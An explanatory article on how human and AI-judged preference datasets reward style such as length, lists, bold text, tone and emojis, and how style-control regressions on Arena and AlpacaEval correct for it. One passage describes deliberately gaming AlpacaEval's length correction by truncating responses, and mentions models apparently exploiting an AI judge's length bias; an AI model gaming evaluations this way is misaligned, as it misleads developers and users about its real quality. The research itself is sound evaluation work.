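# How preference datasets encode style: measuring tone, formatting and verbosity across models and tasks

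## What a preference dataset records, and what counts as style

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts to AI language models, each with two or more responses and a record of which response a rater preferred. Developers use these datasets to rank models by how often their responses are preferred, and to train them. They usually train with a reward model, a separate model that learns from the recorded choices to score new responses. Both uses treat the rater's choice as a sign of which response is better. But raters judge a whole response, so their choice can depend on its facts, length, layout or tone.

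*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of responses that differ only in style. Several models explain the acronym HTTP, all correctly. GPT-5.5's response is very brief. The Claude and Mistral models write more engaging responses, with more bold text and emojis, and Claude's is the wordiest.

In a simpler version of this case, one response reads "HTTP stands for Hypertext Transfer Protocol." The other reads "Great question! HTTP stands for Hypertext Transfer Protocol," with the full name in bold and a globe emoji at the end. These form a response pair, which is two responses to the same prompt shown side by side for a rater to choose between. If the rater picks the decorated one, it becomes the chosen response and the plain one becomes the rejected response. The dataset stores the prompt, both texts and that label. The facts are the same in both, so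 the rater either liked something about the greeting, the bold text, the emoji or the extra words, or picked at random. Researchers can separate these explanations only with many votes, on pairs that differ in different ways. In most real pairs, the facts differ as well.

### The datasets

Most of the research on style in human preferences draws on eight datasets.

- Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where visitors type any prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, and researchers have since worked with several later releases.
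- compar:IA is the French government's arena, open to the public since October 2024, with the same blind comparison of two models. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French.
- HH-RLHF comes from the AI company Anthropic and holds about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with early models and pick the more helpful of two responses, or, when the task was to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one.
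- PRISM covers 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 models, many of them about values or controversial subjects. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked participants to score each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", so a preference here is a gap between two scores.
- Community Alignment, from Meta, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, two thirds of them in languages other than English. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, offered four candidate responses at a time and collected written reasons for 44% of the choices.
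- HelpSteer3-Preference, from Nvidia, has 40,476 response pairs on general, scientific, coding and multilingual tasks, with responses from 17 models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, gathered three to five independent judgments per pair, and their annotators worked from long written guidelines.
- MultiPref has about 10,000 response pairs, and each carries five votes: two from experts, two from non-experts and one from GPT-4-Turbo. The last is an AI annotator, a language model that labels which response in a pair is better or shows some feature more.
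- Stanford Human Preferences consists of 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums, so people wrote the responses. The Stanford team inferred each preference from the comments' scores, counting a comment as preferred if it outscored one that had been there longer.

### Prompts, responses and votes

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

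Pr(p) × Pr(rA, rB | p) × Pr(y | p, rA, rB)

Here p is the prompt, rA and rB are the two responses, and y is the label, 1 if the rater prefers rA and 0 if the rater prefers rB. The vertical bar means "given". Somebody asks something, usually one or two models answer, and a rater chooses. The formula follows these steps from left to right, and style can enter at each one.

How much style matters, and which aspects of it, depends partly on the prompt. A request for a limerick is partly a request for a style, while a request for a date leaves little room for it. Kirk and colleagues asked each PRISM participant for two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial. Whether a response sounds neutral or partisan matters when the topic is abortion or religion, but not when it is a pasta recipe. Typical response length also varies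 with the prompt. In Wang and colleagues' data, responses to coding prompts average 2,101 characters and responses in the multilingual part average 1,157. They attribute the lower figure to scripts such as Chinese and Korean, so character counts are not directly comparable across parts of the same dataset.

How researchers generate responses also determines much of what a preference dataset records, before anyone rates them. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues instructed all 21 models to stay within 50 words, partly so that length would not confound the preferences. PRISM is therefore a poor source of evidence on whether people like long answers. From the second turn of a conversation onward, both responses come from the model that the participant rated highest at the start. These pairs are more alike in style and content than the opening responses, and their scores are closer.

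Community Alignment gave its annotators the same instruction as PRISM, to start conversations about values. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses vary more in style, in tone and in whether the model answers at all, while Community Alignment's vary more in topic and have a fairly constant style. The likely reason is that PRISM drew its opening responses independently from many models, whereas for Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues told one model to write several responses that represent diverse values.

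The vote also depends on who the raters are and what they have been told. Chatbot Arena gives raters no grading rubric because its operators thought it difficult to set a consistent one across so many users. Bai and colleagues also left the meaning of "helpful" largely to their crowdworkers' intuition. They told the crowdworkers that lying is not helpful, but found that they still often preferred responses with broken web links, which only made the responses look sourced.

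HelpSteer3-Preference is at the other extreme, with guidelines that tell annotators to generally prefer a response whose paragraphs, lists or tables make it more readable, and to lean slightly towards the shorter response in a tie. When these annotators favour a well-formatted answer, they may be following instructions rather than expressing their own taste. Reddit voters can see a comment's current score, and a high score attracts more votes, so the labels in the Reddit dataset partly reflect what earlier voters thought.

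### Measurable and expressed preferences

A style feature is a property of how a response presents its content, such as its length, bold text, lists, emojis, friendliness or humour. A program can count words or headings, but friendliness takes judgment, so researchers describe the feature in words, such as "has a friendlier tone", and ask an annotator which response in the pair shows it more. A feature of style or behaviour described this way is called a trait. Findeis and colleagues prefer asking for a comparison because picking the friendlier of two responses is easier than giving every response a friendliness score that stays consistent across a dataset.

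Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed preferences. A measurable preference is a feature that differs between the responses in a dataset's pairs, so the dataset could reveal a preference about it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response raters chose. If both responses in every pair contain the same number of emojis, or none, then no number of votes will show whether raters like emojis. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who can choose only between an apple and a banana, and so cannot reveal that they want a mamey.

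They also tested it. Their experiment concerned values rather than style, but the logic carries over. They took PRISM's prompts and prepared three sets of candidate responses:

- responses sampled independently from one Llama model
- PRISM's original responses from 21 models
- responses from the same Llama model, this time with an instruction to write four that represent diverse values

An AI judge then labelled the pairs in each set according to one fixed value, for example always preferring the more traditional response, and the researchers trained models on the results. When trained on either of the independently sampled sets, the models beat their original versions on that value at a rate close to chance, so adding twenty more models had not helped. When trained on the deliberately varied set, they won around 70–90% of the time. The judge applied the same criteria to every set, so the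 improvement came from having responses that differed on the value being judged.

A feature has to vary before raters can express a preference about it, but it may still predict nothing on average, either because raters don't care about it or because half like it and half dislike it. Even a feature that does predict votes may not be the reason for them. If the most accurate model in a dataset also uses the most bold text, bold text will correlate with winning even if no rater noticed it. Movva and colleagues, who find their features automatically with a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder, say that they are describing correlations. They add that a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause the raters' choices. In the bold text example, a model trained on the votes may well learn to use bold text as well as to be accurate.

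### Where style shades into substance

The HTTP pair was easy to analyse because one can remove the greeting, bold formatting and emoji without losing information, but many other features can't be removed without losing some.

If a user asks how compound interest works, one response might give only the formula, while another also follows £100 at 5% a year through two years to £110.25. The second is more verbose by word count, but for some readers the added example will make the idea clear. The list of 40 traits that Findeis and colleagues test reflects this difficulty in separating style from capability. They define a personality trait as a characteristic that sets a model's responses apart and that people do not commonly consider a capability, yet their list includes "provides more examples" and "is more factually correct" as well as "uses more emojis".

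A list of steps is harder still to classify, because the same list can count as style or substance depending on the prompt. Instructions for setting up a router can use the same words in a paragraph or a numbered list. The numbers are layout, but they also make the order explicit and help readers keep their place. Wang and colleagues classify formatting based on the request. Their guidelines count formatting that improves readability towards clarity. But if the user asked for a table and got a bullet list, the annotator must treat that as a failure to follow instructions, which falls under correctness and carries more weight.

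They treat length in a similar way. Responses of the same length can be succinct for one prompt and verbose for another. Irrelevant detail counts against clarity, and missing information counts against correctness. Apart from these effects, length is supposed to decide only ties. This division is sensible in principle, but the single overall vote does not preserve it, so anyone who later finds that longer responses win cannot tell whether annotators were rewarding completeness or bulk.

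Refusals are also hard to classify because they can differ from other responses in both content and style. A response that declines to help differs greatly in content from one that gives the user what they wanted. But two refusals of the same request may differ only in style, as when one is a short apology and the other a lecture. Researchers therefore classify refusals in different ways. Movva and colleagues mention refusal alongside style and tone when they describe how PRISM's responses vary. Findeis and colleagues put "refuses to answer the question" under safety and harm but "has a more avoidant tone" under tone, though both labels could easily apply to one response.

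As a rough test, a feature counts as style if an editor could remove it and still leave the user with everything they asked for. Emojis and bold text usually count, worked examples usually don't, and whether lists do depends on the prompt. Length mixes padding with information in proportions that vary from pair to pair. Any estimate of how much raters like "style" therefore depends on which features the researcher counted as style, and an estimate of how much they like length will nearly always include some preference for substance.

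### From votes to ratings

To rank models, someone has to turn a pile of pairwise votes into one number per model. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and predicts wins from the difference between two strengths. With s₁ and s₂ for the strengths of two models, Chiang and colleagues use it in this form:

P(model 1 beats model 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(s₂ − s₁))

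Equal strengths give a probability of one half. If model 1 has strength 1.2 and model 2 has strength 0.7, the exponent is −0.5 and the probability is about 0.62, so model 1 should win about 62 of every 100 votes that are not ties. If a third model has strength 0.2, model 1 should beat it about 73% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. This is how a leaderboard can compare models without pairing all of them equally often. Equivalently, the log-odds of a win (the logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing) equal s₁ − s₂.

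Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, so one language model's strength can be set to zero. Chatbot Arena shows some pairings more often than others to collect more votes where the outcome is least certain. Chiang and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to votes from rare pairings.

Leaderboards usually publish these strengths as ratings on a chess-like scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Multiplying a strength by about 174 converts it to this scale, so the gap of 0.5 in the example becomes about 87 points. Reward model scores can be treated as strengths too. Bai and colleagues convert their reward model's scores to points with the same factor, and they check the model by testing whether a given difference in score goes with the share of votes that the curve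 predicts.

The formula includes the identities of the two models but nothing about what they wrote. If raters like bold text and one model uses it in every response, the extra wins raise that model's estimated strength and can't be distinguished from wins for accuracy. Separating the two requires adding terms to the regression for features such as length and formatting.

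## Counting length and formatting, and estimating their effect on votes

The simplest way to look for style preferences is to use a program to measure each response's length and check it for bold text, lists or emojis. Researchers then compare the results for chosen and rejected responses.

### Comparing averages

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted seven features in four collections of response pairs, all from the GPT-4 era:

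- Arena, with votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena
- AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares each model's responses with those of a fixed baseline, itself a version of GPT-4
- UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored responses separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average score decided the preference
- RLHFlow, a mixture of open datasets that includes HH-RLHF, Stanford Human Preferences and UltraFeedback itself

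The table shows the average length in words and the percentage of responses with each feature. Each cell lists the value for chosen responses first, then the value for rejected ones. An affirmative response contains a phrase such as "Sure, here are".

| | Arena | AlpacaEval | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Mixed |
| Response pairs | 49,865 | 169,927 | 61,135 | 700,000 |
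| Length (words) | 192 / 160 | 325 / 239 | 198 / 175 | 167 / 140 |
| Bold text (%) | 7.6 / 4.5 | 42.8 / 16.8 | 3.2 / 2.6 | 2.4 / 1.7 |
| List (%) | 38.8 / 31.7 | 61.7 / 50.0 | 34.5 / 27.9 | 15.0 / 10.8 |
| Emoji (%) | 0.73 / 0.62 | 1.99 / 1.40 | 1.08 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.61 |
| Exclamation mark (%) | 18.5 / 15.8 | 23.3 / 21.8 | 22.5 / 24.0 | 15.4 / 15.9 |
| Link (%) | 1.20 / 1.08 | 1.58 / 1.32 | 3.17 / 2.32 | 2.15 / 1.89 |
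| Affirmative (%) | 7.3 / 6.5 | 10.1 / 9.1 | 10.9 / 11.7 | 5.6 / 5.2 |

In all four collections, the chosen responses are longer and more often contain bold text and lists. They are 20% longer on average on Arena and 36% longer in AlpacaEval. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both prefer longer responses and those with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative phrases. They also conclude that GPT-4's preference is typically stronger, and that only GPT-4 prefers responses with emojis and links.

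The table supports the first part of this claim better than the rest. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4's preference for length, bold text and lists looks stronger than people's. But the gap in exclamation marks between chosen and rejected responses is largest among Arena's human voters, and it is reversed in UltraFeedback. Emojis are also slightly more common in Arena's chosen responses, but the difference is about 55 responses out of nearly 50,000, so it is weak evidence either way.

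A more basic problem with averages like these is that features often occur together. In the first version of the paper, from 2024, one example is a request for five countries that start with S. GPT-4 preferred a response that began "Sure, here are five countries" and continued with a numbered list. The rejected response, also correct, was the single line "Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Singapore, Senegal". This choice adds to the counts for length, lists and affirmative phrases, even if only one of the three affected GPT-4's judgment.

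The averages also mix up a feature with the models that use it. AlpacaEval is an extreme case because every pair includes the same baseline. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) lists 19 of the baseline's competitors as of March 2024, and none of them won more than 35% of its comparisons. Most of the chosen responses in AlpacaEval therefore probably come from the baseline. If so, the 42.8% figure for bold text largely describes how one strong model formats its answers, and GPT-4 might have chosen those answers for their content.

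The cleanest way to estimate a feature's effect is to change only that feature in a response and then ask for a new judgment. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues did this with AI judges. For votes that people have already cast, researchers need a statistical method that compares responses that are otherwise similar.

### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, introduced such a method in August 2024 and called it style control. *Does style matter?* explains that the ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings already come from a logistic regression, a standard way to predict an outcome with two possible values. Each vote is a row of data with a column for every model, containing 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for the others. The regression multiplies each entry by that model's strength and adds up the results, which gives the left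 model's strength minus the right model's. This difference is the log-odds that the left model wins.

Style control adds more columns to the same row. They record how the two responses differ in length, headers, bold text and lists. If A is the left model and B the right one, the formula becomes:

log-odds that A wins = s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z is the difference between the two responses in one style feature, and each γ is the style coefficient for that feature. The models' strengths stay the same from vote to vote, while the z values depend on the two responses being compared. LMSYS describes this as treating length as another competitor with its own Arena score.

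The regression estimates all the strengths and style coefficients together by minimizing a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the actual outcome. If the formula gives A a 56% chance of winning, the penalty is 0.58 when A wins and 0.82 when B wins.

An invented example shows how this separates a model's strength from its style. Suppose models A and B meet in 1,000 comparisons. A's response is one unit longer in 900 of them, and A wins 65% of those. In the other 100, A's response is one unit shorter, and A wins 53%.

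A wins 638 of the 1,000 votes, so the ordinary Bradley-Terry model estimates its lead as 0.57 in log-odds. But its log-odds of winning are 0.62 when its response is longer and 0.12 when it is shorter. The midpoint, 0.37, is A's estimated lead at equal length. The style coefficient for length is 0.25, the distance from the midpoint to either figure. At equal length, A's expected share of the votes is 59% instead of 64%. Style control reduces its lead by about 34 points on the chess-like scale.

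The calculation works only because A's response is sometimes the shorter one. If it were always one unit longer, we could not tell from these votes whether people preferred A or just preferred longer responses. Arena avoids this problem by estimating a single length coefficient from the votes on all models, so other pairings can supply the missing information. This assumes that extra length has the same effect for every model and every prompt.

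### How to measure a difference in length

LMSYS does not use the plain difference in tokens, the word pieces in which language models read and write. It divides the difference by the total:

(A − B) / (A + B)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives −20/1,020, or about −0.02, for responses of 500 and 520 tokens. For responses of 20 and 40 tokens, it gives −20/60, or about −0.33. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens, but a reader would hardly notice the difference in the first pair, while in the second pair, one response is twice as long as the other.

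AlpacaEval's length correction uses a different formula:

tanh((A − B) / σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the length differences, a measure of how large they typically are. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero and flattens towards 1 and −1. Dubois and colleagues chose it because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns. The formula depends only on the absolute gap, so it treats the two 20-token gaps as equal. The next table compares the formulas, assuming for illustration that σ is 200 tokens.

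| Length of A and B (tokens) | (A − B) / (A + B) | tanh((A − B) / σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 and 520 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| 20 and 40 | −0.33 | −0.10 |
| 1,000 and 1,400 | −0.17 | −0.96 |
| 100 and 500 | −0.67 | −0.96 |

Arena's formula suits length, since answers on the site range from one line to several pages, but it works less well for formatting. Comparing one header with none gives a value of 1, and so does comparing ten with none, because the formula divides the difference by the total. The header, bold and list terms therefore partly record whether only one of the responses uses the feature.

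After this step, LMSYS normalizes each feature so that the coefficients are comparable. It doesn't specify how, but this is usually done by dividing by the feature's standard deviation. With that method, a coefficient gives the change in log-odds for a one-standard-deviation difference between the responses, and we interpret Arena's coefficients this way in the rest of this section.

### The 2024 coefficients

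LMSYS fitted the regression three times, with different sets of style features.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When two models are equally strong and their responses have the same formatting, a response that is longer by one standard deviation wins about 56% of the time. This follows from its log-odds of 0.249, since 1 / (1 + e^(−0.249)) ≈ 0.56. The same advantage in lists alone gives 50.8%, in headers 50.6% and in bold text 50.5%. A response that is one standard deviation ahead on all four features would win 58% of the time. Length accounts for most of that gain over 50%, and LMSYS calls it the dominant style factor.

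A model that writes long answers has an advantage of six extra wins per hundred votes in most of its comparisons, which is enough to reorder the leaderboard.

The length coefficient of 0.249 is worth 43 points on a chess-like rating scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Arena explains that it multiplies its coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000 to bring them into the range of chess ratings. The 1,000 shifts every model equally, so only the 400 affects the conversion. Multiplying 0.249 by 400 gives about 100 points, but on that scale a 400-point lead means odds of only 2.7 to one.

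Both descriptions can be true if Arena expresses the strengths in base-10 logarithms before multiplying by 400. Its explanation does not give the base, but 43 points is more plausible because the stated aim is to resemble chess ratings. The win probability is 56% on either scale.

### Why the coefficient for lists falls

When the regression includes only formatting, lists have a coefficient of 0.111. Adding length lowers it to 0.031, a fall of 72%. Both regressions use the same votes, so the drop comes entirely from controlling for length.

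Responses with more list items tend to be longer. If length is missing from the regression, the list coefficient picks up part of the effect of length as well as its own. For small effects like these, the relationship is roughly:

list coefficient without length ≈ list coefficient with length + (length coefficient × extra length that comes with lists)

Filling in the numbers gives 0.111 ≈ 0.031 + 0.249 × 0.32. The fall is what one would expect if a response that is one standard deviation ahead in lists is typically about a third of a standard deviation ahead in length. The 0.32 is inferred from the coefficients, and LMSYS did not measure it directly. Headers and bold text also lose much of their effect for the same reason.

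By contrast, adding the formatting features reduces the length coefficient only from 0.267 to 0.249, because they have little effect of their own that the length coefficient could have included.

The larger list coefficient estimates how much better a response with more lists does, including the effect of the extra words that usually come with them. The smaller one estimates the advantage over an equally long response with fewer lists. If a developer tells a model to use more lists and its answers get longer as a result, the gain could be closer to the larger figure.

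The length coefficient reflects both padding and useful content. LMSYS notes that a worked explanation can make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, so style control may also remove some real quality.

### What happens without model strengths

A regression on style alone shows why the model terms matter. In a personal blog post, Liu (2026) used about 98,000 of the 140,000 votes in Arena's public release to try to predict the winner from 11 text features, including word count, several kinds of formatting, reading level, and scores for flattery and hedging. The regression did not include which models wrote the responses.

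The model ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the strongest predictor. The number of bullet points had a slightly negative coefficient, and the flattery score had no detectable effect.

But stronger models may also write longer answers, and a regression without model terms then attributes the effect of their strength to length. Liu checked this by looking separately at matchups between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. In these matchups the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14, so most of the apparent effect of length had depended on comparisons between unequal models.

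In these close matchups, style still ranked wins above losses 58.5% of the time, compared with 53% for the models' overall win rates. This is evidence that style has a small effect that model strength does not explain. Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched goes too far, because 58.5% is not much better than guessing and the 11 features did not capture most of what decided those votes.

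### Length control for an AI judge

Dubois and colleagues had applied the same idea to AlpacaEval a few months before Arena adopted it. AlpacaEval has 805 fixed instructions. The tested model and the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both respond to each one, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's response is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

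Asking for more detail easily inflated the win rate. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard responses was 22.9% when it was told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

They wanted to know what a model's win rate would be if its responses were as long as the baseline's. Their regression has three parts:

log-odds that the model wins = (s_m − s_b) + φ × tanh(length difference / σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × d

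The first term is the difference in strength between model m and baseline b. The second adjusts for length, whose effect φ is estimated separately for each model. The third accounts for the instruction, where d measures how difficult it is for the baseline and ψ measures how much a model's results depend on that difficulty. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length difference to zero and average the predicted chance of winning across instructions. The result is still an ordinary win rate, so a model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline turns 30% into 70%.

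With this correction, the baseline's win rate moved to 41.9% for the concise version and 51.6% for the detailed one. Some other models kept more of their advantage from writing at length. Claude 2.1's length-controlled win rate was 18.2% when concise and 30.3% when detailed. These figures can't show whether the correction was incomplete or the detailed answers were better.

Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's order of models with Chatbot Arena's, which had no style control at the time. With length control, the rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. It probably rose because the AI judge overvalued length compared with Arena's voters, who also favour longer responses, and because developers had learned to take advantage of this. Length control lowered the scores of several open models with long responses, which the researchers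 think had exploited the judge's bias. The improvement in correlation was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07).

They also tried two simpler corrections. One averages two win rates for each model, one from the instructions where it wrote more than the baseline and one from those where it wrote less. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. These reached correlations of 0.95 and 0.96, but both were more sensitive than the regression to requests for short or long answers.

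The regression can itself be gamed, as the researchers showed. They cut nearly all of a set of GPT-4 responses to a few characters, keeping intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%. But because every short response lost and every response of normal length won, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length.

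To limit this, Dubois and colleagues added a penalty for large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results first to the model's weakness and only then to length. The penalty lowered the cheating score to 12.2%. Arena is less exposed to this trick because all its models share one length coefficient, which one model's results can barely change.

### Loading time and Showdown's length curve

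Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) applies style control to a different kind of arena. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, runs a chat application where people use whichever model they like. It occasionally asks them to compare their current model's next response with another model's, without showing which is which.

Because one of the models has already been part of the conversation, Scale AI adds a term to the regression for any advantage or disadvantage this brings. It also adds a constant, which can absorb a general tendency to favour one side of the screen. The style terms are the differences between the two responses in three quantities:

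- the number of tokens
- the number of Markdown elements, such as headers, list items and bold passages (Markdown is the simple markup that chat applications turn into formatted text)
- the time the response took to load

The token term is the difference in token count between the two responses, without Arena's division by the total or AlpacaEval's flattening curve. An extra 500 tokens therefore counts the same whether the responses are short or long.

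All three features predict winning, which is surprising for loading time because few people enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that users may see a longer wait as a sign that the model is thinking harder, but warns that an unmeasured factor could explain the result. For example, the model may really be thinking harder. Scale AI found that versions of Claude with extended thinking did better than the standard versions on difficult prompts. The strength terms account for a model that is always slow, but not for one that takes longer on some prompts and answers those better.

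Scale AI also plots a response's win rate against its length advantage. A response that is 2,000 tokens shorter than its competitor wins 20% of the time, and one that is 2,000 tokens longer wins 67%. These rates add up to 87%. They might be expected to add up to 100%, because every comparison with a 2,000-token gap includes one response of each kind.

Ties probably account for the difference. Showdown's users can also answer "both good" or "both bad", and the plot shows these votes separately from wins and losses. If the two sides are otherwise interchangeable, then at a gap of 2,000 tokens the longer response wins 67% of the votes, the shorter one wins 20% and the remaining 13% are ties. Excluding ties, the longer response wins 77%. An advantage for one side of the screen, or for the model already in the conversation, could also make the curve uneven, but ties alone could explain the figures.

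The 77% is much higher than the 56% from Arena's coefficient, but the two measure different things. A gap of 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 English words, far more than the difference between most pairs of responses. The curve also doesn't control for other differences between responses. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest responses on Showdown, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was also at the top of the ranking before style control, so some of the longer responses may have won because a strong model wrote them.

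### Corrections for other influences on votes

The same regression can correct for influences other than style. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into comparisons partway through. Arena noticed that users in these chats favoured the response on the left and models from the same organization as the one they had already been talking to. It added a regression term for each to keep these preferences from affecting the models' ratings.

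A set of style terms that works for one kind of task may not suit another. In August 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, LMArena returned its web search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because it had noticed that style affected votes differently there and wanted to study this before correcting for it. LMArena has since published its ranking code, including the extension for style, so outsiders can fit the regression with their own features.

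### Adding tone and emojis

Length and formatting don't measure the style of the language. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and the tone of the response to Arena's regression. They had noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive and wanted to know whether this helped those models in the rankings.

Chen and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the chatbot's tone in each conversation, with five categories from very negative to very positive. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or very cheerful, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "very negative" covered anger and sarcasm. They told the model to ignore the user's messages and the subject matter, so a calm account of a disaster should count as neutral.

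The researchers fitted the regression with all the style features, and then again with only tone and emojis.

| Feature | All style features | Tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold text | 0.014 | – |
| Emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
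| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |

Length still has by far the largest effect, almost the same as in 2024. A positive tone is associated with winning, and a neutral or mildly negative tone with losing. The tone effects shrink when length and formatting are included, much as the effect of lists did, which suggests that positive responses also tend to be longer or more heavily formatted.

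Chen and colleagues also calculated how often each tone beat each of the others. Very positive responses won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. These figures suggest a much larger effect than the coefficients do, but they don't control for other differences between the responses. If newer models are both more cheerful and more capable, part of the 64% is due to their capability.

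Very negative responses don't fit the general pattern. They beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54%. Chen and colleagues think this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asks for an insult and a model that politely avoids giving one fails the task. A single coefficient for very negative tone is close to zero because it averages these prompts with others where sarcasm was unwelcome.

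The emoji coefficient is also close to zero, but voters may still care about emojis. Both versions of the regression include tone, so they compare responses in the same tone category that have different numbers of emojis. The annotator judged tone from the whole response, and a row of smiling faces could easily move a response from "positive" to "very positive". Any appeal those emojis added would then appear in the tone coefficients.

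## Measuring tone, friendliness and humour with AI annotators

No symbol marks friendliness the way asterisks mark bold text, so a program can't count it. "Great, another question about commas!" contains a compliment and an exclamation mark but could be sarcastic, while "Take your time, this part confuses most people" is friendly without either. An annotator has to read the response to judge its tone. Labelling 10,000 response pairs for 40 traits takes 400,000 judgments, so researchers usually use an AI annotator.

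### Comparing responses instead of scoring them

Findeis and colleagues have the annotator compare two responses instead of scoring each one, because a friendliness score of 6 would have to mean the same for a poem as for an answer to a tax question.

Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, compared the two approaches on campaign advertisements, statements from congressional hearings and survey answers about immigration. They also had human judgments of which text in a pair showed more fear, negativity or grandstanding. When they asked language models for scores from 1 to 9, the scores clustered on a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B gave most advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Different models' scores agreed moderately at best, even within one model family.

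Asking the models to compare pairs of texts produced better measurements than asking for scores. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, worked at least as well as comparing pairs. For example, a model that gives 60% to a 6 and 40% to an 8 produces a score of 6.8. The case for comparison is therefore strongest when researchers would otherwise use the single number the model writes. Licht and colleagues also cite earlier research in which human coders ranked texts more reliably by comparing them than by rating them one at a time.

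Comparing responses can also make AI annotators easier to distract. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), AI judges were told to assess only how well a response followed the user's request. Making a response more assertive, wordy or flattering changed their choices between two responses much more often than it changed the scores they gave each response separately. An annotator looking for the friendlier response could be distracted by length in the same way.

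Comparison labels are also easy to check against the votes in a preference dataset, because the annotator and the rater choose between the same two responses.

### How Feedback Forensics labels a dataset

Findeis and colleagues built their open-source toolkit, Feedback Forensics, on this idea. They first posted the paper in September 2025 and have since revised it. The method has four steps:

1. Take a set of response pairs, each with its prompt.
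2. Add the label to be explained. To study raters' preferences, this is the vote. To study one model's style, it is a label that always picks that model's response, and the toolkit skips pairs where the model wrote both responses or neither.
3. Ask an AI annotator, usually Gemini 2.5 Flash, which response shows each trait more.
4. Measure how often the trait labels pick the same response as the vote or the model label.

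The documentation for the data released with Feedback Forensics illustrates this with two short stories. In one, a black cat prowls the rooftops at night, and in the other, a golden retriever finds a lost toy in the park. The rater prefers the cat story, and the annotator also picks it as the one that "evokes a sense of mystery". One match means little, but if mysterious stories win far more often than they lose across thousands of pairs, raters' choices correlate with mystery or with something that often accompanies it.

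For each trait, the annotator can answer A, B, "both" or "none". "None" means the trait does not apply to the pair. "Both" is for yes-or-no properties that the two responses share, such as refusing to answer. In all other cases, the annotator is told to choose A or B "even if you are unsure". It labels many traits in one call, which keeps the method cheap. Findeis and colleagues estimate that all the new labels for the current version of the paper cost slightly less than $150.

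Their standard list has 40 traits in five groups:

- format (8 traits), including "is more verbose" and "uses more emojis"
- tone (10), including "has a friendlier tone", "is more polite" and "uses more casual language"
- engagement and sycophancy (10), including "uses more humour" and "compliments the user's question or prompt"
- safety and harm (6), including "is more offensive" and "refuses to answer the question"
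- reasoning and justification (6), including "makes more confident statements" and "is more factually correct"

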